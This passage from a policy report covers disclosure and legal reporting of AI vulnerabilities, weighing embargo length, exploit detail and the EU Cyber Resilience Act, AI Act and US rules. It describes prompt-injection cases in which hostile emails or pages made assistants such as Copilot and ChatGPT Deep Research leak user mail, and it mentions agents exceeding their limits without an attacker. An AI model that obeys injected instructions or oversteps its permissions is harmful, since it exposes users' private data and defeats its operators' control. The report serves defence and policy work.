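When anyone can download a model, its developer can't recall the copies. The developer can release a corrected version, ask hosting sites to remove the old one, and publish the old file's cryptographic hash so that people can recognise it. But it may not know who has the file, and it can't make anyone switch, including someone who wants the flawed version, perhaps because a jailbreak works on it. Other developers may also have fine-tuned the model and published the result under a new name.

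CSET compares AI systems that vendors can't or won't patch to old software such as Windows XP, whose users have to protect themselves once support ends. For a downloaded model, the company running it is usually the only one that can act. It can put checks around the model or replace it, but only if it learns about the flaw. An ordinary embargo gives the vendor time to release a fix. Here a complete fix may never come, so keeping the flaw secret instead gives the companies running the model time to add protections.

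### How long to wait

Vendors can reasonably argue for more time to fix AI flaws before they are published. Retraining is slow, and a hurried fix may fail, as Microsoft's first attempt did in April 2025. If Aim had published after 90 days, it would probably have described a working attack on a product many businesses were using.

The argument for a deadline is that vendors otherwise have little reason to hurry, and an attacker may find the same flaw first. A firm deadline matters even more when a flaw has no complete fix, as with a jailbreak, because a finder who agrees to wait for one may never be able to publish.

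Some AI fixes are also fairly quick. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that could send a user's Gmail data to an attacker. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and had fixed the flaw by early August. The two Copilot flaws reported in February 2024 and January 2025 each took about four or five months to fix. Three cases that researchers chose to publicise can't establish a normal repair time, but 90 days was enough for only one of them.

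CERT/CC doesn't think one deadline suits every case, because a company that runs an online service can often update it for everyone quickly, while the maker of a device may have to replace the hardware. For a hosted assistant, it would be fair to agree on a publication date at the start and extend it only if the vendor has already reduced the danger and can show progress on the rest. The email assistant's maker can turn off sending on the day it confirms the report. If it chooses not to, it has a weak case for asking the finder to wait longer than 90 days.

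### How much detail to publish

Microsoft's one-sentence description and Aim's long technical account are near the two extremes of how much detail to publish. Detailed accounts let other companies test their own products, and Aim hoped that publication would make vendors with similar flaws "wake up". CSET goes further and recommends prioritizing proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations of an attack, partly because AI systems often adapt to each user. A defender may therefore have to attack a system to find out whether it is vulnerable.

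The objection to publishing is that attackers can read the same account. CSET considered this risk fairly small, because attacks on machine learning tended to be unreliable and to do less damage in the real world than in the laboratory. That view was reasonable then, but it is less convincing now that AI assistants can read mail and use tools. EchoLeak worked on a widely used product, and many attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked on models from several developers. Microsoft's server changes made Aim's exact email harmless to Copilot users, but the method could still be useful against other products.

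A finder can publish in stages. She can first explain what the attacker gains, which safeguards failed and how to test for the missing check, leaving out the hostile email. She can give the email privately to the vendor, a coordinator and other companies whose products are likely to be affected, then publish it once they have had time to act. If people can download the model, she may decide never to publish the email, since some copies will always remain vulnerable.

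### Whether to tell vendors or users first

Finders normally tell the vendor first because the vendor can fix the flaw, but CSET argues that this reason is weaker for AI. If vendors can offer only slow and partial fixes, users must make more of the security decisions themselves, and they need to know about a flaw to do so. CSET therefore recommends that disclosures inform and empower users and their security staff "rather than just vendors", and that they emphasise mitigations, which reduce harm without removing the flaw.

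However, warning users also alerts attackers, since no one can warn thousands of businesses in secret. With EchoLeak, the vendor could remove the danger for everyone, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. ShadowLeak also supports telling the vendor first, because the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers and customers might have found no trace of the theft in their own browser and security logs.

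It is unclear whether Copilot's customers could have protected themselves if they had known. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's FAQ page, *EchoLeak*, blames Copilot's default configuration and mentions that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft may have added that option later, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches introduced something similar. If the setting already existed, businesses were exposed for months to a risk they could have avoided by accepting a less useful assistant.

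Security specialists have also resisted the idea that AI needs a separate process. A workshop that CSET held with Stanford's Cyber Policy Center in July 2022 recommended experimenting with ways to extend existing security processes to AI. Vendors could still tell users more under those processes, which already allow them to publish a workaround before they have a patch, especially if attackers are using the flaw.

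Who is told about a flaw, and when, should depend on who can act on it. For a hosted product, the finder should tell the vendor first, and the vendor should warn customers early if they can protect themselves by changing a setting. For a downloaded model, the developer and the companies known to run it should be told at about the same time, and the public after them.

### An advisory for the email assistant

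Once the company has added its recipient check, it should publish an advisory even though customers have nothing to install. They need to decide whether to investigate past leaks and whether to leave the sending feature on. A useful advisory would include:

- what a stranger could do, in plain words, and which permissions made it possible
- the dates on which the service was vulnerable, since customers can't look up a version number
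- whether the company searched its own logs for earlier attacks, how far back the logs go and what it found
- what it changed, distinguishing the recipient check, which blocks every unapproved address, from any filter that only makes attacks less likely
- the results of the tests after the fix, such as "no successes in 300 attempts with the reported email", with the date and the model version
- what an injected email can still do, such as leave a warning out of a summary
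- any setting that reduces the remaining risk, and what the customer would lose by using it

A company will most want to leave out the list of remaining risks. An advisory for the PDF viewer doesn't need one, because version 4.3 no longer contains the bug. But the email assistant will still read strangers' messages with the same model, and a customer who sees only the word "fixed" may give it access to more sensitive mail than before.

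## Reports that the law requires, and reports of incidents

The email assistant's maker has so far handled the finder's report as a matter of good practice. If criminals start using the flaw, the law may also require the company to tell a public authority, in some cases within a day.

A vulnerability report describes how something could go wrong, while an incident report describes something that did. The flaw the finder demonstrated in her own mailbox is a vulnerability without an incident. If a hospital's AI system misreads a scan and a patient goes untreated, that is an incident, but it may not involve a vulnerability, since nobody attacked the system. The law separates the two less clearly. The European Union's main duty to report vulnerabilities begins only after an attacker has used one, and by then there has usually been an incident as well.

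### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is an EU regulation on the security of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the website for filing reports that day. Jones Day (2026) points out that the duties also cover products that were already on sale.

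Manufacturers have to report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, which the Act defines as one where there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A prompt injection that criminals use against customers would qualify. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an attacker breaking into a developer's servers and replacing the model weights that customers will receive in the next update.

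| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The duty depends on whether an attacker has used the vulnerability, not on how severe it is. A critical flaw like EchoLeak would not have to be reported, because no attacker is known to have used it. The Act's introductory text also says that vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing should be exempt from compulsory notification, so a researcher's report doesn't by itself trigger the 24-hour deadline.

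The reporting period starts when the manufacturer "becomes aware", a phrase the Act doesn't define. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission told companies in its guidance of 27 July 2026 to interpret the phrase as they would for personal data breaches. Under the EU guidelines on data breaches, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and it may investigate briefly first. The Commission's guidance is not binding.

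The manufacturer files one report through ENISA's platform, which sends it to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. A company with no establishment in the EU uses the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, the country of its importer, its distributor or the largest number of its users. Markovic warns that a report sent to the wrong country may be invalid, in which case the company has to file it again. In the platform's first release, staff have to type each report into a web form, in English.

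The national team normally passes the report on to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. It can delay this for security reasons, for instance while a finder and a vendor are still working towards an agreed publication date. In rarer cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability or incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national team may.

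### Applying the Act to the email assistant

The company first has to work out whether its assistant is a product under the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, software that a user installs, such as a phone app or a browser extension, is a product under the Commission's guidance. The guidance excludes a web application that people use only through a browser, unless the application supports the functions of a covered product.

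If customers use the assistant only on the company's website, the company probably has no duty to report under the CRA. If the company also offers a phone app, the app is a product, and so are the company's servers that read and send mail for it, because the app can't work without them. The same missing check could therefore be reportable at one company but not at its competitor, though customers face the same danger. The larger developer's model is probably not part of the product, because the company didn't design it or have it designed.

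Suppose the company does have an app. The finder's 12 successful attacks don't trigger the duty, because she attacked only her own mailbox. But the company finds in its logs that a stranger's email made the assistant forward a real customer's accounts. Staff confirm this at 10:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 and turn off the sending feature that afternoon.

The early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10:00 on Thursday. Turning off the feature is a mitigating measure, so the final report is due by 21 December, even if the model producer needs months to retrain the model. That report has to describe the vulnerability, its severity and impact, and the remedy, and give any information about the attacker. The company should include its attack success rate and explain which risks remain, because the form was designed for flaws that a security update removes.

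The Act exempts small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report. The company may also have obligations under data protection law, because the leaked messages probably contained personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally requires the customer whose data was leaked to notify a regulator within 72 hours, and the company has to tell that customer about the leak without undue delay.

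Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in a third-party component only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If criminals hijack a rival's assistant that uses the same model, the email assistant's maker does not have to report it, even if its own product is just as easy to attack.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact point where users can report vulnerabilities. The contact point can't rely only on automated tools, so an AI company could not make its chatbot the only way to reach it. Under the Act's introductory text, disclosure policies should accept reports from any individual or organisation, including the independent researchers whom SP 800-218A doesn't clearly cover. The Act encourages EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, but it gives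 researchers no safe harbour itself.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and adds duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Three of its articles matter here.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who receives public benefits and running critical infrastructure. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, all of which are in NIST's taxonomy. Article 15 doesn't require anyone to report a vulnerability. A high-risk product that also falls under the CRA can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the CRA's, if its declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection. Orrick reports that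 the Commission may publish more guidance on how the two laws fit together.

Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

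The provider must tell the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. An incident can be reportable even if no one attacked the system. For example, a recruitment system could cause a reportable incident by unlawfully rejecting women because of a pattern in its training data.

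Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models adversarially, protect them against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later under the Act's timetable.

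The dates for high-risk systems are less settled. The Act as published in 2024 applied Articles 15 and 73 from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, they would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. A provider should take its deadline from the current consolidated text, because many summaries still give the original dates.

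An ordinary email assistant isn't a high-risk system, so its maker would not report the leak under Article 73. Article 55 might apply to the model's producer, but leaked accounts would seldom count as a serious incident. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and nobody has been harmed, neither law requires the developer to report it, because there is no incident under the AI Act and no exploited vulnerability under the CRA.

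### Voluntary standards

Britain published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover the whole life of an AI system. Under the code, developers and system operators should publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy, and should prepare and test a plan for managing incidents.

ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's approach to disclosure and is also voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract, and an assessor can check a product against it.

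Someone judging a supplier can check this requirement more easily than the one in SP 800-218A, which doesn't insist on a public policy, because they can look for the policy on the supplier's website. The British requirement and its ETSI successor still leave much to other standards. They don't specify whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability or how many times a vendor should try to reproduce a problem before rejecting a report.

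ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, such as poisoning and model extraction. It is closer in purpose to NIST's attack taxonomy than to a disclosure procedure, so an organisation that adopts it would still need ISO/IEC 29147 and ISO/IEC 30111 to handle reports.

### The position in the United States

Federal civilian agencies have to accept vulnerability reports. In September 2020, CISA ordered them to publish disclosure policies and to extend those policies over time to all their internet-accessible systems. An AI assistant on an agency's public website is such a system, so a finder should have somewhere to report a leak from it. The order covers security vulnerabilities in general and has no separate rules for AI.

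Contractors' duties vary. Defence contractors, for example, must report cyber incidents affecting certain military information within 72 hours. In March 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require many federal contractors to adopt disclosure policies in line with NIST's guidelines. Most other companies have no general federal duty to accept or pass on reports about their AI products.

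States can require more, as California does in SB 53, a law signed in September 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law concerns catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't cover the leak from the email assistant.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a centre where companies and government can share information about threats to AI, and for federal agencies to tell the private sector about known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. It would also have CISA add AI to the government's instructions for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities. These measures rely on cooperation and do not oblige private developers to report anything.

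In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required NIST and CISA to update two public catalogues, the NVD and the CVE programme, to cover AI vulnerabilities. A House committee approved a narrower bill that year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which also concerned the NVD. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. NIST has now stopped adding details to most CVE records, so a similar bill would achieve little without money for analysts.

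### NIST's work on incidents

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 and published its findings that November as IR 8621. In its announcement of the report, NIST says incidents include attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

The workshop had to consider whether existing advice is enough. NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, covers cybersecurity incidents in any organisation. NIST (2025) finalised the current version, Revision 3, in April 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, showed that an AI system can play several roles in a cybersecurity incident. It may be the target, or an attacker may use it to write more convincing phishing emails. In the attack on the email assistant, the attacker both targets the assistant and uses it to extract the data.

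In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote that organisations were deploying AI systems faster than they were updating their response plans. For example, a company might have a good plan for a stolen password but no record of which model version was running when its assistant sent the accounts.

IR 8621 names several areas for future work:

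- updating SP 800-61 and NIST's other guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents
- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare
- monitoring systems and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying what model developers, deployers and users are each responsible for

The last item matters most for the email assistant. The model producer may have the only record of what the model did, the system producer knows which messages it sent, and the acquirer knows whether those messages were confidential. If no contract covers who shares what after an incident, each may have too little information to decide whether it must report.

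At the workshop, NIST proposed two lines of work. One would update existing practice for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. The division is sensible because malfunctions need different evidence. Investigators of an attack look for what an outsider did, but when a system malfunctions, they may have to work out why it behaved as it did even though nobody tampered with it.

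An analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, reported in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), gave the workshop a reason to take malfunctions seriously, because 95 per cent of the incidents had involved no attacker. The share of attacks may be higher today, since the analysis covered incidents that reached the public media, companies often keep attacks quiet, and language model agents were not yet in wide use. The finding is still a reason not to rely on vulnerability reports alone, which would have missed most of these failures. In voluntary practices published in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA asked developers to report incidents in which an AI agent exceeded its limits without an attacker's involvement.

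### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that disclosure by companies was mainly voluntary before the CRA. The case for a legal duty is that the company that knows about an attack often has the least reason to report it. It can lose customers by reporting, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Victims of an attack on a hosted AI product may also have no way to discover it themselves. If criminals had used ShadowLeak, for example, ChatGPT's customers would have depended on OpenAI to tell them.

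Voluntary schemes haven't solved this problem, and the FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that developers warn one another. If the law required developers to report to a public body, at least one outside organisation would have a chance to notice that several products had the same weakness.

Opponents of compulsory reporting worry most about what happens to the reports. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that the CRA's 24-hour deadline would give governments a store of unfixed vulnerabilities that spies could misuse and criminals could try to steal. The final Act partly answers this objection, because it requires reports of vulnerabilities only when attackers are already using them and lets authorities limit who sees the details. But the concern is greater for AI than for ordinary software, because a prompt injection may have no complete fix, so its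 description could remain useful to attackers for years.

A duty to report attacks can also discourage companies from looking for them. The CRA's reporting deadline runs from when a manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, so a manufacturer that keeps few logs will have little to report. Even a company that isn't trying to avoid the law could easily miss an attack on the email assistant for months, because the hostile message looks like any other email. Regulators could reduce this problem by checking whether companies monitor their products, instead of judging them by how many reports they file.

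CircleID's opinion article *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime* calls the Act's mandates unworkable and argues for a simpler law that makes more use of AI and existing standards. By early December 2026, the reporting duties had been in force for less than three months, which is too short a time to test that claim. A count of reports alone would not show whether anyone was safer.

A clear advantage of voluntary reporting is that it can cover events that are hard to define in law. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal incident reporting to government from the continuous exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A developer might tell its competitors about a new type of jailbreak long before the jailbreak has harmed anyone. If every such exchange carried a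 deadline and a possible fine, lawyers would probably advise the developer to say less.

It is better for the law to require reports only of attacks that have happened and of serious harm, and to leave everything else to voluntary sharing. The CRA comes close to this, since it also allows anyone to report vulnerabilities and near misses voluntarily, although ENISA's platform did not yet accept such reports at launch. Its main weakness for AI is that it excludes products people use only through a browser. A customer can't tell from an AI assistant's behaviour whether the CRA covers it, so a business that buys one should have the contract require the supplier to report attacks by a set deadline.
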